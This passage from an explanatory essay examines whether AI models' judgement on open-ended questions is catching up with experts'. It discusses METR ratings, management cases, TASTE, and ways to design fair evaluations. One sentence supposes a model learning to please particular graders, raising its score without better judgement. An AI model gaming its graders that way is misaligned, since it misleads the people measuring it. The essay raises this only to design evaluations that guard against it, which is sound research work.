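| Models lack context | Give models the same files and background as the experts | Models catch up with the experts on the same items |
| Models don't put in enough effort | Give models days to work, with tools and a partner to criticise their drafts | Scores keep rising as the time increases |

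In the training experiment, the experts who mark the new tasks have to be different from those whose verdicts trained the model. Otherwise the model might learn that those experts like short introductions and dislike surveys, which would raise its score without improving its judgement.

Researchers also need settled questions that are as hard as the judgement questions, and they could write both kinds about the same cases. For the woman with the small thyroid tumour, the settled question might be in what share of similar patients the tumour grew by 3 millimetres or more within ten years. The judgement question would be what to advise her. The researchers could keep the pairs in which specialists do about equally well on both questions, after allowing for disagreement among the people who set the standard. If models then did better than specialists on the settled questions and worse on the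 judgement questions, neither the subject nor the difficulty of the questions could explain the difference.

### Is the gap closing?

Some of the evidence suggests that models are catching up with people on judgement. METR's ratings for evaluation design went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. Scores for judging arguments rise with general capability, which has been improving fast. On the management cases, GPT-4 scored 42% and o1-preview, released about 18 months later, scored 86%. Models have also improved greatly on the Remote Labor Index, although its projects test technical skill as well as judgement.

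TASTE is a counterexample, since newer models did not clearly beat older ones on it. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, discussing METR's update with MIT Technology Review, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and that much more work was needed to understand them.

Models' judgement could also catch up with people's while falling further behind the models' own performance on settled questions. Suppose a model's judgement improves from that of a student to that of a junior researcher in one year. That is fast progress by human standards, but at METR's current rate the time horizon on checkable tasks would grow tenfold in that year. Naam's figures suggest that something similar is happening in everyday work. OpenAI's internal task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

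METR could measure progress on judgement more reliably by repeating the evaluation-design task every year and mixing in some designs from earlier years without saying which they are. If the staff gave the old designs the same scores as before, higher scores for the new ones would reflect a real improvement. If the staff had become stricter, as experts may well do after reading hundreds of similar proposals, they would give the old designs lower scores than before.
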